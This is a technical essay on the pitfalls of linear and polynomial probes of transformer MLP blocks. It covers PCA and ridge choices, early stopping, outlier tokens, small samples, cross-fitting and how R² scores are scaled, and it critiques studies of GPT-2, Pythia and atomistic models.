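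Yao and colleagues' comparison of probe directions may also depend on k. Probes trained on one dataset reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but the directions from the two datasets had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4. They conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions. However, they ran PCA separately on each dataset, so each probe's direction lies in the subspace spanned by its own 64 components, and two directions can't be closely aligned unless their subspaces overlap. They compared AUROC with the full space but did not compare directions, so it is unclear how much of the misalignment comes from compression.

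Gao and colleagues measured how the ridge penalty λ affects a probe's accuracy and direction. Their method, RAPTOR, tunes λ on validation data for each model, layer and concept. They compared it with a fixed λ of one divided by the number of training examples, which is equivalent to C = 1, the value Kazei used. Neither method uses PCA. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average across all layers, six models and six datasets. The gain varied widely between labels. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 0.1 points on statements about cities and 7.7 points on hate speech, so a default penalty that works for one label may work poorly for another.

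To test how stable the probe directions were, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time, and averaged the absolute cosine between pairs of directions. The median across 18 model-dataset combinations was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed penalty. Difference of means gave even more stable directions, but its accuracy was about 7 points lower than RAPTOR's. Any two refits share about 80% of their examples, so directions from separate samples would probably agree less.

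Their theory explains why the penalty affects both measures. It assumes normally distributed inputs with equal variance in every direction, and lets the numbers of examples and coordinates grow in proportion. The learned weights then split into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length s at right angles to it. The penalty influences both lengths, and two probes trained on independent samples have a cosine of roughly

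a² / (a² + s²)

Accuracy depends on the same ratio, a/s. In this model, a penalty that improves accuracy also stabilises the direction, and the weights cannot move away from the true direction without losing some accuracy. This is because the model assumes equal variance in all directions, so there are no low-variance directions in which the weights could change with little effect on accuracy. Real activations, such as the GPT-2 inputs that Whipp measured, have very unequal variances.

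Gao and colleagues tested the theory's predictions of accuracy on real activations. When they varied the number of examples, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86. The test did not cover the theory's prediction about directions.

A sweep over the number of components k and the ridge penalty can also measure how stable the probe's direction is, with little extra computation. If PCA computes z = W(x − μ) and the probe's weights on z are w_z, its weights in the original coordinates are Wᵀw_z, so the analyst can compare probes fitted at different k. For each combination of k and penalty, the analyst can report the cosine between these weights and a reference probe's, and the correlation between the two probes' held-out scores. If the cosine is low but the correlation is near 1, the weights differ mainly along directions in which activations barely vary,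 which matters for steering but not for detection.

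## What can go wrong in the linear fit that defines the residual?

Any mistake in the first regression becomes part of the linear residual δ. Suppose W* and b* are the best possible linear map and constant, and Ŵ and b̂ are the ones the analyst obtains. The residual that goes on to the second probe is then

δ̂ = δ + (W* − Ŵ)x + (b* − b̂)

where δ is the residual of the best map. The extra terms are linear in x and come from the fit, not from the block's nonlinearity. A sweep over k and α uses the same δ̂ in every cell, so a mistake in the first fit affects the whole grid, and a flat result can't reveal it.

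### How linear the blocks are

Whipp's survey gives the most detailed set of linear shares. Whipp solved for each least-squares map exactly, using about 15,000 tokens per block with 20% held out for scoring. The survey numbers the blocks from 0.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
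| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The shares range from 0.22 to 0.996, and neighbouring blocks can differ sharply. Balogh fitted polynomials to δ at two layers of GPT-2, blocks 9 and 11. On Whipp's figures, δ accounts for about 73% of the output variance at block 9 and 29% at block 11.

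GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of blocks and GELU activation function, yet block 1 is 95% linear in one and 45% in the other. Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural". The survey shows that the activation function doesn't determine linearity, but the two models also differ in other ways. Pythia runs attention and the MLP block in parallel on the same input, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence. Balogh thinks this is the likely reason Pythia's blocks are harder to replace with linear maps. Neither author trained a pair of models that differ only in this arrangement, so the question is open.

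### Stopping the fit too early

Whipp's main warning is that fitting the linear map by gradient descent, as many researchers would, can give a very poor fit. On block 1 of GPT-2, a linear layer trained this way reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scores 0.95 on the same data. The layer took about 50,000 steps to converge.

The cause is the spread of the input variances. Gradient descent learns the coefficient along each principal direction at a rate proportional to the variance λ_j along it. If training starts from zero with step size η, the fraction of the coefficient still missing after t steps is

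(1 − ηλ_j)^t

The step size has to stay below 2/λ₁, or the coefficient along the strongest direction will diverge. With η = 1/λ₁, the missing fractions are:

| Variance relative to the strongest direction | Missing after 3,000 steps | Missing after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 0% |
| 1/10,000 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 1/30,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

The last row matches Whipp's condition number for the covariance matrix of GPT-2's MLP inputs, about 3 × 10⁷. The table describes plain gradient descent. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight behave differently, so the table explains the slow convergence but doesn't predict the exact score. A fit can also reach its final R² long before the weakest directions converge if those directions contribute little to the output.

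An analyst who stopped at 3,000 steps would put the linear share at 0.25 and treat the other 75% of the variance as nonlinear, even though 70 of those 75 percentage points are linear. A second probe with linear terms could therefore score as high as 0.93 on this δ̂ without finding any curvature, and might well do so at every reasonable k and α.

Comparing two trained models doesn't solve the problem. Whipp also trained a layer that adds products of inputs to a linear map, and on the same block this layer got close to the exact linear score in about 3,000 steps. Comparing the models at that point would have attributed 0.70 of R² to the products, which actually contributed about 0.002. Almost all of the difference arose because the layer's factorised form made it easier to train.

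Solving for the map directly, without inverting the covariance matrix, avoids these problems. Balogh and Whipp both do this, and Balogh uses the singular value decomposition because it stays numerically stable on badly conditioned inputs. Analysts who do invert the matrix should use double precision, because single precision carries about seven significant digits and a condition number of 3 × 10⁷ can leave none of them accurate.

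### Outlier features and outlier tokens

A few coordinates with very large values account for much of the spread in variance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding of values up to 3,000 in GPT-2's second-to-last layer. The paper distinguishes outlier features, which are large at most positions, from massive activations, which are far larger but occur at only a few tokens. GPT-2 Medium has both. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the same coordinates are unusually large at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token.

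MLP blocks help produce these values. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces them in GPT-2 small to the first MLP block, which turns the position vector of the first token into very large values on a few coordinates. Later layers use these values to direct attention to that token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports massive activations at the first position in nearly every model tested, regardless of which token is there.

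Layer normalisation limits the size of the rows in the block's input but not in its output, so y can still contain a few rows with enormous values.

Suppose an analyst cuts text into sequences of 128 tokens, and one coordinate of y is 3,000 at the first token of each sequence and near zero elsewhere. If each of the 768 coordinates otherwise has a variance of 1, the first tokens account for 99% of the total variance. A linear map that only detects first tokens then scores 0.99, even though it predicts nothing about the other 127 tokens in each sequence.

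That score wouldn't show that the block is linear, either. If the inputs fall into two tight, distant groups, the dominant part of the data is effectively two points, and a straight line passes through any two points. The same linear map would fit whether the block's response between the groups was straight, curved or abrupt.

### A high score on a few coordinates

Whipp's two most linear GPT-2 blocks look like this. The linear share pools all output coordinates, so it is an average weighted by variance:

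linear share = Σ w_j R_j²

where R_j² is the score on output coordinate j and w_j is that coordinate's share of the total variance. To see what the pooled figure hides, Whipp also reports the median of the R_j² and an effective rank. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions with which a linear map reaches 90% of the full map's score.

| Block | Linear share | Median coordinate | Effective rank |
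|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

Block 2 of GPT-2 has the highest score in the survey, with a linear map that explains 99.6% of the total variance, but the map explains only 16% of the variance of the median coordinate. These figures can both be right only if the variance is extremely concentrated. The map misses at least 84% of the variance in half the coordinates. Since it misses only 0.4% of the total variance, those 384 coordinates together can hold no more than about 0.5% of the total.

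Pythia's block 0 has a lower linear share than the other block but is much more broadly linear, because the fit works for most coordinates and needs hundreds of directions. For many purposes, ranking the two blocks by linear share alone would put them in the wrong order.

Whipp argues that the 0.996 is still meaningful because replacing block 2 with its linear map raised perplexity by only 0.77, but the paper's table gives the 0.77 increase for block 1.

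First tokens may explain the rank-1 maps. Whipp recorded one row per token from sequences of 128 tokens, so the data for each block would include over a hundred first tokens, which would produce one dominant direction. Refitting without them would test this explanation.

Sparse autoencoders show how large the effect can get. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them to reconstruct the residual stream of ten models. In GPT-2's middle layer, the first principal component held 97% of the variance. They split the unexplained fraction of the variance into two parts:

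total unexplained = w₁ × (unexplained on the first component) + (1 − w₁) × (unexplained elsewhere)

If the model reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, the fraction of variance it misses elsewhere is larger than the reported fraction by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁), where w₁ is the first component's share of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. These results are for the residual stream, not MLP outputs, but the algebra is the same for any score that pools squared errors.

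Variance is less concentrated in some models. In those that *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) examined, the largest single coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average and 17% at most. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found much larger outliers in GPT-2 than in the seven other fine-tuned models it covered, and found them least often in the Pythia models. A pooled score is therefore especially likely to mislead for GPT-2, the usual test case, and differences between its linear shares and Pythia's may partly reflect differences in their outliers.

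One remedy is to drop the extreme tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) excludes any token whose squared length is more than 20 times the median, after finding that fewer than one token in a thousand would otherwise dominate its scores. Delisle and Tan found that, for a set of published autoencoders, removing about 0.8% of activations nearly eliminated the gap between the total error and the error outside the first component. Dropping only the first position is not always enough. It reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

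For a probe of δ, the analyst should drop the outlier tokens' rows before the linear fit, because they influence W as well as the score. Results with and without them are still worth reporting, since the model relies on what its blocks do at those tokens. The choice matters even more if the analysis keeps only the tokens with the longest δ vectors, as Balogh's main experiment on GPT-2 small did. If the linear map fits the outlier tokens badly, keeping the top 10% would make them ten times as common in the sample.

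### Too few rows for the number of inputs

The exact least-squares solution is guaranteed to minimize squared error only on the rows used to compute it. With a finite sample, the map also fits accidental correlations between x and the nonlinear remainder, which worsens its predictions on new tokens.

The size of this error follows from the variance of the coefficients. Take one output coordinate whose remainder has variance σ², and treat that remainder as random noise. The coefficient errors then have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X holds the n training rows, and the average extra squared error on a new row is

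σ² · trace(Σ (XᵀX)⁻¹)

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. If XᵀX were exactly nΣ, this would equal σ²p/n for p inputs. In a real sample it is larger, because some directions vary less in the sample than in the population, and the inverse magnifies the shortfall. For normally distributed inputs, the average is σ²p/(n − p − 1), a classical result that Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, rederive. If the true linear share is L, the expected held-out score is therefore about

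L − (1 − L) · p/(n − p − 1)

A coordinate with no linear part at all doesn't score zero. It scores about −p/(n − p − 1).

This may explain a puzzling result for TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger model in which Whipp probed two blocks. The median output coordinate scored −0.02 in the early block and −0.21 in the deep one, meaning that the best linear map did worse than predicting the mean. Whipp takes this as a sign that the blocks strongly resist linear approximation, while treating the result as "directional only". TinyLlama has 2,048 inputs per block. With 12,000 training rows, as in the main survey, the formula gives

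2,048 / (12,000 − 2,048 − 1) = 0.21

which is the deep block's score with the sign reversed. Whipp doesn't make this calculation or state how many rows the TinyLlama fits used, so the close match could be a coincidence. But if the number of rows was similar, a score of −0.21 is what least squares would produce on a coordinate with no linear part, and the early block's −0.02 would correspond to a true linear share of about 0.15. The pooled scores of 0.04 to 0.07 would correspond to about 0.20 to 0.23. TinyLlama's blocks would still be far from linear, though less so than the published scores suggest.

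For the smaller models in the survey, with 768 inputs, the ratio is only 0.07. That barely changes the high scores but raises GPT-2's lowest from 0.22 to about 0.27. The effect is too small to explain the gap between Whipp's scores of 0.67 and 0.74 for GPT-2's eleventh block, since doubling the tokens should add only about 0.01.

Real activations are not normally distributed, which probably makes the error larger. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives a similar formula for leave-one-out cross-validation, with an extra factor for how evenly the rows influence the fit. The expected error rises when a few rows lie far from the rest, and in a small simulated design with skewed inputs, this factor raised the error by about a third. Sudjianto and Burakov found in simulations that their formulas understate the error for heavy-tailed inputs in small samples. The remainder of an MLP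 block is also a fixed function of x, not random noise, and neighbouring tokens are not independent rows. The formula is therefore best used as a warning. A direct check is to refit the map on half the rows. If the held-out score drops noticeably, the full sample is probably too small as well.

How this error affects the second probe depends on which rows each fit uses. If both fits use the same training rows, δ̂ has no correlation with x on those rows, so the second probe can't learn the error, but on held-out rows the error acts as noise and lowers the probe's score. If the second probe is fit to rows that the linear fit never used, the error is a fixed linear function of x that the probe can learn.

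With p = 2,560 inputs and n = 10,000 rows, p/(n − p − 1) is 0.34, so about a quarter of the variance of δ̂ on new rows would be estimation error. A second probe that predicted the true δ perfectly but none of this error would score only 0.74. A probe that found no nonlinear structure could score up to 0.26 by predicting the error. With GPT-2's 768 inputs and 70,000 rows, the ratio is 0.01 and the problem almost disappears.

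### What the replacement costs measure

Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* provides a larger test case. It covers six models of very different widths, with 10,000 tokens for each linear fit. The table shows the rise in perplexity when a linear map replaces one block, and adds the error ratio that the formula gives for each width.

| Model | Inputs (p) | p/(n − p − 1) | Cheapest block | Most expensive block | Blocks tested |
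|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0.11 | +1.6% | +12.3% | 23 of 24 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.15 | +0.38% | +3.7% | 36 of 36 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.08 | +8.6% | +117.9% | 5 of 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.11 | +3.1% | +28.6% | 6 of 24 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 0.26 | +7.4% | +31.7% | 6 of 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 0.34 | +1.9% | +513.2% | 32 of 32 |

Balogh's ridge penalty of 0.01 does almost nothing to prevent overfitting. With 10,000 rows, it halves a coefficient only if the variance along that direction is one millionth. For directions with much more variance, the fit is nearly the same as ordinary least squares.

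Estimation error could have made the two widest Pythia models look less linear than they are, but it can't be the main reason that linearising reduces performance more in Pythia than in GPT-2. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M have the same width and number of rows, yet the performance drop is about twice as large for Pythia-410M at both ends of the range. Pythia-160M has the lowest ratio in the table and the second-largest drop. GPT-2 Large is wider than GPT-2 Medium but has the smallest drop of any model. Balogh also finds that the median drop shrinks as Pythia models grow, while estimation error alone would increase it.

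The low cost for GPT-2 Large doesn't rule out estimation error in other models. The error is proportional to what the best linear map misses, so it is small for a nearly linear block, even a wide one, and grows as the block becomes more nonlinear. The first block of Pythia-2.8B, with its cost of 513%, is an obvious candidate for a refit on 100,000 rows, which would reduce the ratio from 0.34 to 0.03. If the cost stayed near 513%, the cause would be the block itself or how later layers depend on it.

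Perplexity also weights errors differently from least squares. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the block raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. The linear fit minimises squared error in the output, so it gives no extra weight to the few tokens where an error raises the loss sharply.

Perplexity after fine-tuning is an even weaker measure of how linear the original blocks were, because the rest of the network can adapt to a poor linear map. When Balogh replaced four middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps, perplexity rose by 17.9%. After the other parameters were fine-tuned, it fell to 10.2% below the original model's level, and to 13.5% below with more training. Balogh argues that the nonlinear blocks had been "actively harmful", but the same amount of fine-tuning without any linear maps lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version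 with learned gates, which mix the linear map and the original block, did better, at 17.3%.

### Linear signal left behind by a ridge penalty

A penalty on the first fit reduces estimation error, but it also leaves part of the linear signal in δ̂. Call this penalty α₁ to distinguish it from the α of the second fit. Ridge keeps a fraction s_j²/(s_j² + α₁) of the least-squares coefficient in direction j, so the fraction it leaves in the residual is

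α₁ / (s_j² + α₁)

With 10,000 rows, the fractions are:

| Variance along the direction | α₁ = 0.01 | α₁ = 100 | α₁ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 99% | 99.99% |

Balogh's ridge penalty of 0.01 leaves almost none of the linear signal in the residual, except along input directions with extremely low variance. A penalty chosen by cross-validation could be much larger, especially for a wide model with few rows of data.

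Even mild shrinkage can distort the second result. Suppose the best linear map explains 90% of a block's output variance, and the ridge penalty keeps 90% of the coefficient in every direction that matters. The linear signal left in the residual has a tenth of its original amplitude and therefore a hundredth of its variance, or 0.9% of the output variance. The measured linear share falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, which is easy to miss. But the true δ accounts for only 10% of the output variance, so the leftover linear signal makes up 8% of the variance of δ̂. A second probe could score 0.08 without finding any nonlinear structure, about twice what Balogh's cubics scored at Layer 9 of GPT-2 small.

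This problem is worse for blocks that are closer to linear. If the best linear map explains 99% of the variance and the penalty again shrinks each coefficient to 90% of its value, the linear part that the fit misses makes up almost half of the variance of δ̂.

Leftover signal can also produce a misleading pattern across a sweep. Ridge leaves the largest fraction of the signal unfitted in low-variance directions, and PCA drops those directions when k is small. As k rises, the second probe can use them and its score goes up. An analyst could easily mistake this for evidence that the block's nonlinearity depends on low-variance directions. If most of the leftover signal lies in high-variance directions, the score would instead stay flat as k rises and look robust. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as ridge, since it also fits the lowest-variance directions least.

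Removing the linear terms from the second probe's feature list only partly solves the problem, because the remaining terms can still fit linear signal. For a normally distributed component z, z³ is strongly correlated with z and can by itself recover 60% of a leftover signal proportional to z. Products of inputs with non-zero means also have linear parts.

A better check is to fit δ̂ with linear terms only, using all the input coordinates and an exact, unpenalised solution. This fit should explain none of the variance on the rows used for the first fit. Any positive score there means that the first fit was penalised too strongly or had not converged, and the analyst can remove the remaining linear part by subtracting this fit's prediction from δ̂. If the second probe uses other rows, the analyst should run the same linear-only fit on those rows, score it on held-out documents, and count only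 the polynomial's improvement over that score as evidence of nonlinear structure.

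## What can go wrong when a second probe is fitted to the residual?

Even if an exact linear map leaves no linear signal in the residual, the second probe's score can be misleading. The probe may pick up information that the analyst thought was gone, or miss structure that its features can't express. The score can also change with the choice of rows, tokens and scale, even when the block stays the same.

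### Subtracting from the target or from the activations

Residualising a quantity means subtracting a linear regression's prediction of it. When probing an MLP block, the analyst residualises the target, which is the block's output, but not the input x. The second probe tries to predict the residual δ from x, so a good score means that the output depends on x in a nonlinear way that the probe can express.

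Some label-probe studies residualise the representation instead. The analyst linearly predicts the activations from a known variable, such as the identity of the current word, subtracts the prediction, and trains a probe on the remainder. A good score is supposed to show that the activations hold information beyond the known variable.

Residualising the target is easy to confuse with residualising the activations, as happened in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026). The paper studies models that predict properties of molecules and crystals, not text. It measures how much their activations reveal about a molecule's geometry beyond its composition, meaning which elements it contains and in what proportions. The first version residualised the target but left composition in the activations. It reported an R² of 0.78 for one of the models, MACE, on the HOMO-LUMO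 gap, an electronic property of the molecule. Removing composition from the activations of the same model gave 0.29.

### What boosted trees recovered

Steier describes the composition of 2,000 small molecules with six numbers, the fractions of five elements and the atom count. Steier linearly predicts each molecule's activations from these numbers and subtracts the prediction, leaving a residual. As a check, Steier then tries to predict average atomic mass from the residual with a probe. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions and does not depend on geometry, so the probe should score zero if the subtraction removed composition completely.

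Ridge regression scored about −0.003 on the residuals for all six models tested. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same residuals.

The trees succeeded because least squares removes only the linear trace of a variable. Suppose the variable is a standard normal z, and the activations contain z, z² and z³. Subtracting the best linear predictions leaves 0, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. None of these has any correlation with z, so ridge can't recover it. Yet together they identify it:

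| z | z² − 1 | z³ − 3z |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

The second column gives the size of z, and the third then gives its sign. A tree can learn this lookup from examples.

Steier recommends linear probes for residualised representations, but they miss real information that is encoded nonlinearly. On the HOMO-LUMO gap, replacing ridge with an MLP probe raised the score of one model, ANI-2x, from 0.33 to 0.78. Steier attributes the increase to geometric information that ridge could not recover.

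Some of what the MLP probes recover must be composition, however. Composition linearly explains 39% of the variance of the HOMO-LUMO gap, so a probe that recovered none of that part could score at most 0.61. The MLP probes for ANI-2x and three other models all scored higher, from 0.75 to 0.83. Steier's test on isomers could separate the two explanations, because isomers have the same composition but different structures. For the best model, logistic regression identified which of two isomers had the larger gap 94.6% of the time, but Steier doesn't report the same test with an MLP probe.

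In a separate experiment on ANI-2x, Steier compressed the model's 1,008 coordinates to 128 principal components, which retained 99.94% of the variance. Ridge scored 0.33 again, but the MLP probe scored only 0.61. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the size of the MLP probe, so PCA may not explain the whole drop. If PCA explains even part of the drop, a linear probe's score could stay flat across a sweep over k while the nonlinear signal disappeared.

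The boosted-tree warning applies when δ is the representation being probed. For example, a researcher might train a label probe on δ to argue that the nonlinear part of a block encodes part of speech. But δ is a function of x, so an MLP probe might use it to reconstruct information that was already linearly readable in x. The warning doesn't apply when δ is the target, because the analyst is then looking for nonlinear dependence on x.

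### What sixteen products can miss

If the second probe is too restricted, a low score may reflect the probe's limits more than the properties of δ. Whipp's probe of the linear residual adds 16 terms to the exact linear map, each the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Across 36 blocks in three models, these terms raised R² by a median of less than 0.01 and a maximum of 0.13. The gain was essentially uncorrelated with the size of the residual (correlation +0.004).

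These gains are shares of the output's variance. Dividing by the residual's share of that variance converts them to shares of δ:

| Block | Residual's share of output | Gain, as share of output | Gain, as share of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, block 2 | 0.34 | 0.126 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-160m, block 7 | 0.22 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.53 | 0.078 | 0.15 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
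| llama-160m, block 4 | 0.61 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

In one Pythia block, sixteen products explain over a third of what the linear map leaves unexplained. But Whipp's negative conclusion holds for most of the other blocks. In GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks, where δ makes up more than 70% of the variance, the gain is at most 0.008.

Whipp infers that the remaining computation is "higher-order or distributed". The second possibility deserves more weight, because the probe can't represent distributed structure even when that structure is purely quadratic. All 768 output coordinates share the same 16 products, so the probe's predictions vary along at most 16 directions. If δ's variance were spread evenly over 768 directions, the probe could explain at most about 2% of it. The actual limit is the share of δ's variance in its top 16 principal directions, which Whipp doesn't report but which would be easy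 to compute.

The paper limits its negative result to low-order products and acknowledges that a higher rank or another kind of nonlinearity might recover more. It suggests trying degree 3 and above, but raising the rank at degree 2 seems a better first step because the rank is the more obvious restriction.

Early stopping is less of a concern. Whipp stops training when the score on held-out data is best, which guarantees a gain of at least zero and biases it slightly upwards. That bias doesn't weaken a claim that the gains are small. Poor convergence would bias the gains downwards, and the product terms, unlike the linear map, have no exact solution to check the fit against.

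A small gain in R² can still make a large difference to perplexity. In llama-160m's first block, the products raised R² by only 0.002, but with them, replacing the block raised perplexity by 43 points instead of 76. Whipp found almost the same reduction on *Moby-Dick*, from 72 to 40.

### Polynomials derived from the weights

Belrose and Rigg avoid the rank limit by deriving polynomial approximations from a network's weights, assuming that the inputs are normally distributed or a mixture of normal distributions. For a single normal distribution, the best quadratic approximation of an MLP block has a simple form. It is the best linear map plus one squared term for each neuron:

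½ E[GELU″(u)] · ((u − m)² − s²)

Here u is the neuron's input before the GELU, m and s² are the mean and variance of u, and GELU″ is the second derivative of GELU. The block's output weights then combine these terms. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per block, so the full quadratic has up to 3,072 squares, whereas 16 products can be written as at most 32 squares.

The same algebra gives the share of a single neuron's nonlinearity that a polynomial should capture. If u is standard normal, a quadratic explains 94% of the variance that a linear fit leaves unexplained. Neurons that rarely fire are harder to fit. For a ReLU neuron active on only 2% of tokens, a quadratic explains 28% of the nonlinear variance and a cubic explains 66%. ReLU resembles GELU but has a sharp corner.

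These figures are far above the published scores for whole blocks. Such a large gap is possible without any mistake in the probes, because neurons can cancel each other's quadratic parts and real inputs are not normally distributed. But we would also expect low scores from probes with too few products or no cross terms. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by fitting a ridge regression on real text, with the 3,072 squared neuron inputs as features. 70,000 tokens would give about 23 rows per feature, and no PCA would be needed. Neither Balogh nor Whipp reports such a fit.

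Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work. Even for their handwritten-digit classifier, fitting a quadratic entirely in closed form for the mixture of normal distributions required too much computation. Images with 784 pixels give 307,720 quadratic features, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. They instead solved the problem for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and refined the solution by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They regard degree 2 as the practical limit. If the best quadratic fits badly, the method can't be used to find what would fit better.

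### Adding higher-order terms to a label probe

Polynomials have had more success in label probes. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, detect harmful prompts with what they call truncated polynomial classifiers. They train a linear probe on a model's activations z, freeze it, train a quadratic term on top, freeze that too, and continue up to degree 5. The term of degree d is

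Σ λ_r (z · u_r)^d

with 64 learned directions u_r for each degree. Every direction mixes all the coordinates, so the powers include interactions. Freezing the earlier terms lets a user stop after any degree, for example when the linear probe is already confident.

Across four language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the polynomials matched or outperformed MLP probes of the same size. On some models, they improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt. Since 10% is the best case, the typical gain is smaller.

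This doesn't contradict Whipp. 64 directions per degree is ample for a harmfulness probe, which has one output, while Whipp's 16 products are used to predict 768 outputs. The two studies also measure different things, so a product of activations may help separate harmful from harmless prompts even if products explain little of what any MLP block computes.

### Using the same rows for the linear fit and its residuals

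Least squares fits its own training rows better than new ones, so the residuals on those rows are too small. In the extreme case of as many coefficients as rows, every residual is zero and the second probe has nothing to predict. More generally, for each row,

in-sample residual = (1 − h) × residual when the fit leaves that row out

where h is the row's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its influence on its own prediction. The average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of rows. With 768 inputs and a constant, it is 0.01 for 70,000 rows, which is harmless, and 0.38 for 2,000 rows. In the smaller sample, a second probe would train on residuals about 62% as large as those it should have seen, and then face full-sized residuals at test time.

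Tokens with unusual inputs can have high leverage even in a large sample. A token with leverage h = 0.5 looks half as nonlinear as it is, which would affect any analysis that ranks tokens by the length of δ.

Cross-fitting solves this problem:

1. Set aside test documents and divide the rest into, say, five folds.
2. For each fold, fit the linear map on the other four and compute δ only on the fold left out.
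3. Train the second probe on the residuals from all five folds.
4. Refit the linear map on all five folds, use it to compute δ on the test documents, and score the probe there.

Each row's residual then comes from a map fitted without that row. The residuals can still contain a little linear estimation error, which the second probe can learn, so that probe still needs to be compared with a linear-only fit.

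Steier tested a related choice, fitting the composition regression either once on all molecules or separately within each training fold. The separate fits raised scores by 0.04 on average and left the ranking of models unchanged. Balogh doesn't say which rows the linear map for GPT-2 was fitted on. With 768 inputs and tens of thousands of tokens, the choice would make little difference to the average token.

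### Choosing tokens by the size of the residual

Balogh fitted the main polynomials to the 10% of tokens with the longest δ. This selection changes the mix of tokens and can raise the R² of a weak probe.

Suppose δ is a single number with variance 1, the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. The probe's features can express one part, with variance 0.1, but not the other, with variance 0.9. On all tokens, the best possible R² is 0.10. Among the 10% of tokens with the largest |δ|, the variance of δ is 4.4, and a probe refitted to those tokens reaches an R² of 0.33. The two parts have the same sign more often on these tokens, so the expressible part predicts δ better.

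Balogh's best scores on the selected tokens are 0.06 at Layer 9 and 0.26 at Layer 11. In this example, they correspond to 0.014 and 0.07 on all tokens, but the conversion is only illustrative. An MLP block's δ has 768 coordinates, and if its length depended on many of them about equally, selecting tokens by length would barely change the variance of any one coordinate. The effect is strongest when a few directions dominate.

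Fitting the second probe only to tokens with large residuals can also hide structure. A block might be smoothly curved on ordinary tokens and behave like a switch on a few exceptional ones, and the second probe would then miss the curve altogether.

Studying the tokens where the linear map fails most can be worthwhile, but the analyst should also report the score on all tokens and not extend claims beyond the selected ones. Selecting tokens by a property of the text, such as word class, avoids using the target to choose the sample.

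### Quoting a share of the residual as a share of the output

Steier's scores for MACE show how much the scale matters. Besides the 0.78 and 0.29 above, Steier obtained 0.64 by residualising both the activations and the target. This 0.64 is a share of the variance that composition leaves unexplained, which is 61% of the total, so on the scale of the original target it is 0.64 × 0.61 = 0.39. Adding the 0.39 that composition explains gives 0.78, the same as the first version's score. The match suggests that this score included the composition regression's contribution as well as the probe's, though Steier attributes the discrepancy only to composition remaining in the activations.

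Balogh's and Whipp's results for GPT-2 also need converting before we can compare them. At Layer 9, Balogh's polynomials explain at most 6% of δ, and Whipp measured δ as 73% of the output variance, so the polynomials explain at most about 4% of the output variance. Whipp's products add at most 0.8% at that layer, perhaps because there are so few of them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tokens and Balogh scored only the leading components of δ.

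A paper can prevent this confusion by reporting the linear share, the second probe's R² on the whole of δ, and the total R² on the output.

### Fitting in sequence or together

The two-step method fits the linear map first and the nonlinear terms afterwards, whereas a joint regression fits both at once. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024), the two give the same coefficients on the added features if the analyst first residualises those features on the original ones.

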